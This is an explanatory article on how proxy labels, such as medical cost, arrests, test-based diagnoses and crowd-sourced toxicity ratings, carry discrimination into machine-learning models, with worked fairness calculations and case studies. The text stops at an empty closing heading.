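# How labels, proxies and historical records bring discrimination into AI training data, and how far the bias belongs to the model

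## What labels, features and discrimination are

Algorithmic discrimination is the unjust disadvantage that members of some social groups suffer when organisations use computer models to make decisions about people. For example, American hospitals used a model to choose patients for an extra-care programme, and it left out many sick Black patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that the model predicted medical spending instead of illness, and that the health system spent less on Black patients because they had poorer access to care.

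Banks, employers and courts use similar models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. They have some reason to, because statistical predictions have beaten expert judgement in many direct comparisons on fixed tasks. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, cite a 2002 study in which automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate and produced smaller racial disparities. But the models learn from records of what people and institutions have done, and past prejudice and inequality shaped many of those records.

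### Learning from labelled examples

Most models of this kind come from supervised learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples that already have answers. Each example is one case, such as a patient, a borrower or an email. The features are the information about the case that the model receives as input, such as a borrower's income and credit history. The label is the recorded value that the model should reproduce, such as "repaid" or "did not repay" for a borrower.

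*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains machine learning with the example of a spam filter. People label a set of emails as spam or not spam. The computer then finds which characteristics, such as a phrase about miracle weight loss or a certain sender's address, correlate with the spam label. This set of correlations is the model, and it can sort emails that nobody has labelled.

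In this step, which developers call training or fitting, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come as close as possible to the labels. In the method of least squares, the computer subtracts each label (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's output for that case, squares the difference, and searches for the model with the smallest sum of squares. With unlimited data, the best possible model would output, for any combination of features, the share of cases with that combination whose label is 1. If 70 of every 100 past borrowers with a given income and credit history repaid, the next such borrower would get 0.7. In their chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan liken this ideal to a lookup table. Real data never fill the table, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. A training procedure therefore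 has to approximate the table by generalising from the cases it has.

The output is a score, and somebody has to set a cut-off to turn it into a decision. The right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a loan to someone who defaults costs a bank *c*, and that turning away someone who would have repaid costs it *d*. For an applicant whose chance of repaying is *p*, lending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c* and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *d*. Lending therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *d*). If the two costs are equal, the cut-off is 1/2, and if a default costs three times as much as a lost customer, it rises to 3/4. Some organisations set cut-offs by rank instead. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the hospital programme automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile,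 and referred the question to their own doctors if they scored between the 55th and the 97th.

### The true outcome and the label

Training brings the model's outputs close to the labels, and whether that is useful depends on what the labels record. The true outcome is what the users of a system care about, such as illness or ability, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sometimes the label records the true outcome, as when a model of court attendance trains on court records of which defendants turned up for trial. But nobody knows exactly who has committed a crime, so developers who want to predict reoffending use arrests as labels. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do.

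A proxy label stands in for an outcome that is hard to observe. Employers need proxy labels because they can't directly measure whether someone is a good employee. A model trained on performance reviews would learn any prejudices the managers brought to them. Sales figures look more objective, but customers' prejudices can affect them too, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out.

Faults in a label are more serious than faults in a feature. Training can give an unreliable feature little weight and rely on others, but it treats the label as the right answer. Ordinary testing will not expose the problem either. Developers usually test a model by comparing its outputs with the labels of cases kept out of training. If the same people mislabelled the training and test cases in the same way, a model that repeats their mistakes scores well.

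Label bias is error in the labels that is systematic and differs between groups. Clerks who mistype one record in fifty, regardless of whose it is, make the data noisier for everybody, but they don't introduce label bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and judges reliability by references from earlier employers. If those employers called women unreliable for absences that they overlooked in men, a model trained on the references will reproduce the double standard.

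### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" has a technical meaning that is much older than the debate about algorithms. Statisticians call an estimate biased when its average differs from the true value. In an example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, Amazon's predicted delivery times would be biased in this sense if they were always a few hours too early, even though the error doesn't involve any social group.

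Many people also use "discrimination" for any difference between groups. A 2016 investigation, cited by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, examined where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many American cities, the service reached more than twice as large a share of White residents as of Black residents. "Disparity" is a better word for a measured difference like this, since it leaves open whether anyone has done wrong.

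In its moral sense, "bias" means that somebody has done wrong or that an arrangement is unjust. A disparity alone does not prove bias in this sense, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest asking whether the disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. Amazon said it had designed its system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Critics worried that the delivery map might help to maintain old inequalities in cities with a long history of racial segregation. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that a system favouring ZIP codes that end in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry.

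Bias in the statistician's sense and disparity between groups can occur separately. A model that predicts incomes with no average error for any group will still show a disparity wherever the groups earn different amounts. If a model instead overstates everyone's income by the same sum, it is biased in the statistician's sense but does not change the gap between groups.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

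In an influential definition, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen describes discrimination as treating someone worse than others because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially salient group. A group is socially salient if membership of it affects how people deal with one another across many areas of life. Race, sex and religion meet this condition but star signs do not, so a restaurant owner who turns away Scorpios is not discriminating under this definition. Other philosophers would drop the restriction and count any trait, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* (2026).

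An act can meet the definition without being wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen also gives a stricter definition, in which the act must belong to a widespread pattern of similar acts that makes it harmful or disrespectful. Even under that definition, the term "discrimination" is only "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks it is the harm, above all to people who are already badly off. A standard counterexample is a man who fires a woman because he dislikes women, but hides his motive so well that nobody learns of it. She finds a better-paid job, and women as a group lose nothing. It still seems that he wronged her. Benjamin Eidelson would say this is because the man failed to give her interests equal weight, and Deborah Hellman would say it is because such a dismissal carries a demeaning message, whatever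 he privately thought. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that the man showed bad character but did not act wrongly. The disagreement affects how to investigate a model, because an investigator can look for harm in the model's effects, whereas finding a failure of respect requires examining how somebody made a decision.

Law and philosophy both distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic that law or morality restricts as a basis for treating people differently. In employment, housing, lending and education, US law generally protects race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin and age, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. Indirect discrimination is using a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. American lawyers call the first kind "disparate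 treatment" and the second "disparate impact". The encyclopedia's example of indirect discrimination is an employer who dismisses everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. More women than men lose their jobs under this rule. If the employer is a fire department and the work truly requires tall people, some philosophers would say the rule is not indirectly discriminatory, and others that it is discriminatory but justified.

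Discrimination against a woman is direct if seeing her as a woman influences how the decision-maker treats her, and indirect if she is subject to a rule that merely disadvantages women more than men. The distinction does not depend on intention. A manager with an unconscious prejudice can discriminate directly without meaning to, while a misogynist who picks a height rule because it will remove women discriminates indirectly on purpose.

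Lippert-Rasmussen's basic definition covers the height rule only if "because" refers to causes, since being a woman helps to explain why an employee fell below the minimum height. If the word refers to the employer's reasons, the definition does not cover the rule, since the employer may never have thought about sex. Eidelson objects that the causal reading is too broad. It would imply, for instance, that a state that fails to raise funding for middle schools discriminates against every disadvantaged group that the failure hurts most. Philosophers also dispute whether every case of discrimination is either direct or indirect.

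### Measuring a disparity

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness, and most are variations on a few basic comparisons. In an invented example, a bank considers 100 men and 100 women for loans. 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, and the bank approves 50 men and 30 women.

The gap in selection rates compares the share of each group that gets the favourable decision:

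50/100 − 30/100 = 0.20, a gap of 20 percentage points.

A system with no such gap satisfies demographic parity. Regulators sometimes use the ratio of the rates instead of the difference. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the 80 per cent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The rule is for hiring, but if it applied to the bank, the bank would fail, because 30/50 is 60 per cent.

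The true positive rate looks only at people who deserve a yes, and asks how many of them got one. Suppose that the approved applicants include 45 of the 60 men who would repay and 24 of the 40 women:

45/60 − 24/40 = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, a gap of 15 percentage points.

Calibration is a property of the scores themselves. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of the outcome among the people who receive it, and calibrated by group if this holds within each group separately. Say that 20 men and 12 women have a score of 0.5, and that 10 of those men and 6 of those women would repay:

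10/20 = 6/12 = 0.5, so at this score the model is calibrated for both groups.

The requirement is that P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = *r* for every score *r* and group *a*, where *Y* is the outcome, *R* is the score and *A* is the group. Supervised learning often comes close to this without special effort, because the ideal lookup table is calibrated for every group that the features can identify.

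A calibrated score does not guarantee equally reliable decisions. At the invented bank, 45 of the 50 approved men would repay (90 per cent), compared with 24 of the 30 approved women (80 per cent). The scores could still be perfectly calibrated if a larger share of the approved men than of the approved women had very high scores. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a method for choosing decisions that avoids this problem.

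A system usually cannot do well on every measure of equality at once. In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Black and White defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to have received a high-risk score. Computer scientists soon proved that a tool can achieve both kinds of equality only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the impossibility theorem. A disparity on one measure may therefore result from equality on another, which is another reason not to assume that the disparity is wrong.

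To compute the true positive rate or calibration, an auditor compares the model's predictions with either the labels or, where they are known, the true outcomes. The selection rate can be computed without either.

### Two groups of job applicants

A hiring example shows how labels can differ from the true outcome. Groups A and B differ in a protected attribute, and each contains 1,000 job applicants. In each group, 400 people can do the job well. This ability is the true outcome. The firm wants to train a model to pick out good applicants, but it cannot observe ability directly. Its only labels are the verdicts of past managers, who recorded each person as "good" or "not good". They recorded all 400 able people in group A as good, but only 300 of the 400 able people in group B. They recorded everyone else as not good.

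## Labels that measure something other than what matters

A model that exactly reproduced the managers' verdicts would recommend 400 people from group A and 300 from group B, passing over a quarter of the able people in group B. More data or a better training method would not help, because the model already fits its labels perfectly.

In practice, the features seldom show which able people the managers turned down. Suppose the features show only a person's ability and group. The best possible model then gives every able person in group A a score of 1.0 and every able person in group B a score of 0.75, because the managers called 300 of the 400 able people in group B good. With a cut-off of 1/2, all 800 able people pass and the label bias has no effect. But if the firm has 500 vacancies and fills them from the top of the ranking, it hires 400 people from group A and 100 from group B.

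If the features contain information about ability but not about group, every able person scores 700/800, or 0.875, and the two groups fare alike. Label bias therefore produces a disparity only when the features contain information about group. Deleting the protected attribute seldom removes that information, since other features usually contain much of it.

Checking a label's average error won't necessarily reveal the problem. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides for an economics course at MIT, writes the true outcome as *Y*\* and the label as *Ỹ*. In a medical example, the label can be right on average, so that E[*Ỹ*] = E[*Y*\*], and still be too low for Black patients and too high for White patients:

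E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | Black] < 0 and E[*Ỹ* − *Y*\* | White] > 0.

### Medical spending as a label for medical need

The hospital programme that left out many sick Black patients is the best-known real case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined the programme's commercial model, with access that outsiders rarely get to the inputs, the scores and what happened to the patients afterwards. The study covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The model used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical costs in the next. Its features did not include race.

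The score predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an auditor who checked its calibration against that label would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were, however, sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically marked patients for enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes alone implies a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

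Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and more dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

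A simple comparison of average spending would have been misleading. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. The gap between the label and the true outcome appears only in a comparison of equally ill patients.

To estimate how many patients the disparity affected, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically marked for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, so it shows the size of the disparity, not what a better model could achieve.

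In a second experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The first model's label was total cost, the second's was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third's was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

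| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients with far more than their share of costs and illness, so a developer could have defended any of them as accurate. But the Black share of the selected group almost doubled between the first model and the last. The last model, which selected patients for illness, was less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients, because its group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first model's.

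Doctors did little to correct the scores. They could decide whether to enrol patients above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the people who joined the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

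The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. The new label reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity.

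The detailed findings concern one algorithm at one hospital, and the company's check extended them to more patients but not to other products. Similar products probably had similar problems, because cost was the usual label. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them all by how well they predicted cost. But this study doesn't show how large the disparity was in those products. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because it leaves out illness that was never diagnosed or recorded. If Black patients saw doctors less often and had more undiagnosed illness, the true disparity was larger than reported.

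### Arrests as a label for crime

Criminal risk scores have a similar weakness. A model trained on arrests estimates the chance of an arrest, which depends both on whether a person offends and on whether the police catch people who do. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence).

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40 per cent of the people with a certain score are arrested again. Police arrest 80 per cent of those who reoffend in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 50 per cent in the other. The true rate of reoffending is therefore 0.4 / 0.8 = 50 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 0.4 / 0.5 = 80 per cent in the second. The score is perfectly calibrated for arrest, but it overstates the risk of reoffending in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood relative to the other.

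In the dispute about COMPAS, ProPublica could count only the reoffending that reached official records. The unequal error rates it reported therefore concern recorded reoffending, as does the finding that Black and White defendants with equal scores were equally likely to reoffend. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, neither comparison shows how well the tool predicts actual reoffending.

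How closely arrests follow offending depends partly on how the police learn of a crime. Victims and witnesses report many robberies, so the police hear of them even in places where they seldom patrol. Buyers and sellers of illegal drugs have no reason to call the police, so a drug arrest usually requires an officer to stop or search someone. A label that counts only arrests for violent crime is therefore likely to be less distorted than one that counts every arrest. It can still be wrong, because victims don't report everything and the police may solve more cases in some neighbourhoods than in others.

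Arrest records alone cannot show how large the distortion is, because a higher arrest rate could come from more offending, more policing or both. Separating them takes a measure that does not depend on the police, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered or committed. Surveys have errors too, since people forget and conceal things. Obermeyer and colleagues and Autor both point out that measured crime partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups, but neither estimates how much. Autor adds that the resulting records can bring those groups still more scrutiny.

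### Diagnoses as a label for disease

Many medical models learn from test results, and developers commonly label untested patients as healthy. This happens automatically under certain definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because patients cannot meet them without a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Having doctors reread every patient's notes would be more accurate, but it would cost too much for a large database.

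Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) coined the term "disparate censorship" in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* for differences in how often doctors test different groups. "Censorship" here has its statistical sense of a value that is hidden. Such a difference can be medically sensible if one group has a lower risk. The more worrying pattern is undertesting, in which doctors are less likely to test members of one group than members of another with the same risk. Undertesting can occur even when overall testing rates are equal, for example if one group is sicker and should be tested more.

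Let *Y* be 1 if a patient has the disease and *T* be 1 if a doctor orders the test. If the test is always right, the recorded label is *Ỹ* = *Y* × *T*, which is 1 only for patients who are both ill and tested. For patients with features *x* in group *a*,

P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x*, *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) × P(*T* = 1 | *x*, *a*),

provided that the features account for the risk of disease and that doctors base their decision only on the features and the group. Suppose that two patients from different groups each have a 40 per cent chance of an infection, and that doctors test 90 per cent of such patients in one group and 60 per cent in the other. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn risks of 36 and 24 per cent. If doctors then rely on the model to decide whom to test, the second group will get even fewer tests.

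Chang and colleagues used simulated patients to test when undertesting makes a model less accurate for one group than for another. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the two groups had the same features and the same risks, undertesting one of them produced no gap in accuracy, as in the hiring example without information about group. When one group had a higher risk of disease, undertesting that group produced a gap that grew with the severity of the undertesting. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect because it contained few ill patients for doctors to miss, and the gap never exceeded 0.01. Gaps also appeared when the same symptoms indicated different risks in different groups.

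In these simulations, the disease could be predicted perfectly from the features, which is not true of real diseases. Undertesting harms patients even when the gap in AUC is small, because sick people whom doctors fail to test remain undiagnosed.

In a later experiment, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) measured how much accuracy a model can lose. They simulated 20,000 people for training the model and 20,000 for evaluating it, divided about equally between two groups. In the setting they report in most detail, a quarter of the population was ill and doctors tested a quarter of the population. The lower-risk group had half the disease rate of the other group but was twice as likely to be tested. That works out at about 17 per cent ill and 33 per cent tested in the lower-risk group, and the reverse in the other.

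Chang and Wiens compared models' predictions with whether people truly had the disease. Models trained with every untested person labeled as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657. Models trained only on tested people reached 0.815, even though this meant discarding three-quarters of the data. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from false negatives in the labels rather than a lack of information.

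Chang and Wiens also tried a correction that keeps all the data. They first trained a model on the tested people and used it to estimate each untested person's chance of being ill. They also estimated each person's chance of being tested. They then retrained the model on the confirmed results and the estimates together, treating the lack of a positive result as stronger evidence of health if doctors usually test similar people. They repeated the cycle until the estimates settled.

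The corrected models had a median AUC of 0.787, slightly below that of the models trained only on tested people. But their worst AUC across different simulated relationships between features and disease was much higher, at 0.768 compared with 0.623. The accuracy gap between the groups was also smaller.

The same researchers then used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90 per cent of these patients had received a blood culture, so the true outcome was mostly known, and the researchers hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. With their correction, the median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels. Several methods, including the correction, produced a smaller gap between Black and White patients than training on the full labels did, so removing label bias does not guarantee that a model will be equally accurate for every group.

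Evidence from emergency departments suggests that racial differences in testing exist but are often small. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, examined visits to hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, doctors ordered a complete blood count in 69.6 per cent of visits by White patients and 60.5 per cent of visits by Black patients. The researchers then paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, complaint and urgency rating from a nurse. Among these pairs, the figures were 63.0 per cent for White patients and 61.3 per cent for Black patients, so most of the original difference came from differences in the patients or in how urgent their cases seemed.

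Blood cultures showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 10.3 per cent of White patients tested and 9.5 per cent of Black patients. The difference was reversed for troponin, a test doctors use to detect heart damage, which 17.2 per cent of White patients and 19.3 per cent of Black patients had. The results from Ann Arbor were similar. A label that depends on troponin might therefore miss more illness among White patients, so the group with less access to care is not necessarily undertested for every disease. The researchers could not measure how these differences affect a model, because they did not know which of the untested patients were ill.

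### Construct validity and the choice of target

Social scientists faced the problem of proxy labels long before machine learning. They call a quality that they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or medical need, a construct. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is supposed to. To test a label for construct validity, a developer has to say what the true outcome is and look for evidence that the label follows it. A strong overall correlation is not enough. The developer also has to check that people from different groups with the same true outcome get similar labels. Spending correlates strongly with illness but fails this check, because it differs by $1,801 a year between groups of equally sick patients.

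Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that construct validity is not a sufficient test, because a label can accurately measure the wrong thing to predict. They propose a broader standard, representational veracity, under which data must still represent people accurately and responsibly when someone uses them. Reviewers would check whether they can trace the data's history, whether labels and categories still mean what users think they mean, whether the original permission covers the new use, and whether the communities concerned can object. One question the paper suggests is whether a negative label could mean that a person was not tested, rather than that they did not have the disease.

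In one of their shorter examples, the spending case, they say that reviewers doing an ordinary check of construct validity would have accepted cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use and approved the model. Reviewers checking for representational veracity would have rejected it, because cost is not an ethically adequate substitute for need when groups have unequal access to care.

This account is right only if cost was meant to measure the use of care. The programme existed to help patients with complex health needs, and cost fails the ordinary test of construct validity as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the score with illness in each racial group, as a competent review of construct validity would. On this reading, the problem was that nobody had applied the test, which is no reason to replace it.

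Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, so a hospital could openly declare that it wants to enrol the patients who will cost the most. Predicted cost would then be an almost perfect measure of the chosen target. A critic would have to argue that hospitals should not distribute nurses' attention that way, and construct validity cannot settle that objection because it takes the target as given. Adebamowo and colleagues are therefore right that somebody must justify the target separately. They derived their full framework by asking what has to stay the same at each step between collecting data and using them, then checked it against well-known cases. They do not report a trial with reviewers, so it is unknown whether the framework helps reviewers justify a target.

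Justifying the target can also reveal flaws in a label that seems better. Illness is closer to need than spending is, but a care programme does the most good for the people whose health it can improve, and hospitals assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. A patient with five well-controlled conditions might gain less from an extra nurse than a patient with one neglected condition. If so, the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy label.

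### Choosing among imperfect labels

A developer might object that every label is imperfect, and that critics of using cost as a label want a measure of need that nobody has. Cost also has practical advantages. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

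Developers can still choose a better label when no perfect one exists. The hospital already had records of chronic conditions and avoidable costs, and the three-model experiment showed that models trained on these labels selected very different groups of patients. Developers can run the same comparison before they release a product. They can train a model on each candidate label, see who scores highest, and compare those groups using any other evidence they have of the true outcome. This comparison can be useful even if each piece of evidence is imperfect. Illness counts, blood pressure and blood tests all have gaps, but in the spending case they were consistent with one another.

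Comparing how accurately models predict their own labels does not show whether those labels are biased. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) noted that models in the spending case could predict all three labels about equally well, although both cost labels were biased. They proposed instead estimating how many examples a simple neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If a label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two estimates should be close.

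They applied it to 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. When total cost defined high risk, one group of high-risk patients needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other (a difference of 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). When chronic conditions defined high risk, they found no statistically significant difference. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained with every label but were smallest for chronic conditions. The method therefore identified the better label from a small sample, but in a case where the answer was already known, and it cannot show why two groups differ.

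Sometimes the better label comes from asking the people concerned. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, rather than the severity grade radiologists normally assign. The model's scores accounted for much more of the difference in pain between racial groups than the standard grades did. Those grades had obscured some real damage, and a model trained to reproduce them would have done the same.

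If no existing label is good enough, an organisation can collect the true outcome for a small part of the population. The hiring firm could give a paid trial to 100 randomly chosen applicants from each group, whatever the managers thought of them. It should find about 40 able people in each. If the managers had approved all 40 in group A but only 30 in group B, the firm would know that its records miss about a quarter of the able people in group B. It could then correct the labels or stop using them. The estimate would be rough with so few people. The managers would have recognised 75 per cent of the able people in group B, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

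Random choice matters because people whose outcomes are already known are seldom typical. Doctors test patients who seem ill, and Chang and Wiens found in simulations that a model trained only on tested patients can do well or badly depending on how those patients differ from the rest. When very few people had been tested, none of the methods they tried did much to reduce the gap between groups. Testing a random sample of the patients doctors would normally leave out would supply the missing information, at least where the test is cheap and safe.

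No equivalent exists for crime. A court cannot find out which defendants reoffended undetected, so surveys can at best indicate how far arrests misrepresent offending across a whole group, and they cannot correct any one person's label. Some labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, record a paid rater's opinion, so it is unclear what an audit would compare them with.

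## Labels that record an annotator's judgement

Sometimes the outcome a model learns to predict is itself a judgement that no hospital or court record contains. Developers who want a model to recognise toxic posts, or to tell a better answer from a worse one, pay people to label examples. These annotators, or raters, are often crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments.

The developer writes guidelines that define the categories, recruits a pool of raters, shows each item to several of them and merges their votes into one label. Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, is a typical case. Its raters saw each comment alone, without the comment it replied to, and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic" (Yue, 2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic*). Most comments had four raters. Yue counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters chose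 one of the two toxic answers. By this rule, 7.6 per cent of 1.25 million comments were toxic, and a vote of "hard to say" has the same effect as a vote of "not toxic".

### Categories, raters and the merging rule

Bias can enter through the available categories, the choice of raters and the rule for combining their votes. The wording of the question alone can change the labels a great deal. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers about tweets in African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. The workers answered "yes" 26.9 per cent of the time when asked whether a tweet was offensive to them, and 42.5 per cent of the time when asked whether it could be offensive to anyone.

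Outsiders often cannot find out who the raters were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half gave no information about the raters' demographics. It also found that the most common way to merge raters' labels was a simple majority, used in 48 datasets. Extra raters settled disagreements in 27 datasets, and nine left out the items on which raters disagreed.

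A majority vote can produce label bias. In an invented example, a platform wants to find posts that their intended readers would consider insulting. It collects 100 posts in a dialect and 100 in standard English. Ten posts in each set are insulting, and every rater recognises them. Another 40 of the dialect posts contain a friendly phrase that outsiders mistake for an insult. Five raters judge each post, and three of them don't know the dialect.

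On each of the 40 friendly posts, the two raters who know the dialect vote correctly, but the other three outvote them by choosing "toxic". The platform therefore labels 50 of the dialect posts as toxic, compared with 10 of the others. The 40 mislabelled posts make up 44 per cent of the 90 harmless dialect posts.

More raters from the same pool would not help. Suppose the platform draws raters at random from a large pool in which 40 per cent know the dialect. Those who know it would be in the majority on 32 per cent of posts with five raters per post, but on only 15 per cent with 25.

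### Toxicity labels and African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues found a similar pattern in two large Twitter datasets. In the first, at least three crowd workers voted on whether each of 24,783 tweets was "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The second had 99,996 tweets with five votes each. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that were more likely to be in African American English were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first dataset (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match) and "abusive" in the second (0.36).

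They then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that the raters had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in English associated with White users. The classifier was therefore adding mistakes to whatever bias the labels contained. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5, probably because the raters had called so many of those tweets offensive. In a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to flag a Black author's tweet as a White author's.

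In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

A correlation between dialect and labels does not prove that the raters were wrong. The first dataset's creators had searched for tweets using terms from a hate-speech database, which may have picked out unusual tweets in one dialect or the other. An experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues provides better evidence. They collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was prompted to think about the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5 per cent of the time. The share fell to 33.1 per cent with the dialect and 30.1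 per cent with the race prompt. Because the tweets were the same, many of the original votes must have depended on what the raters knew. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Three-quarters of the workers in that experiment were White, but recruiting more Black raters might not have changed the ratings much. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that race was a poor guide to how people rated posts in African American English. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, and another 173 rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Among the 641, Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in the dialect, although only about 80 of the raters were Black.

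Raters' attitudes mattered more, especially for posts hostile to Black people. The higher raters scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they considered these posts (a correlation of −0.57). For posts in African American English, the same scale correlated very weakly in the opposite direction (0.09). In the study with more posts, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. A pool of raters that matches the population by race can therefore still produce skewed labels.

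### Recent work on who disagrees

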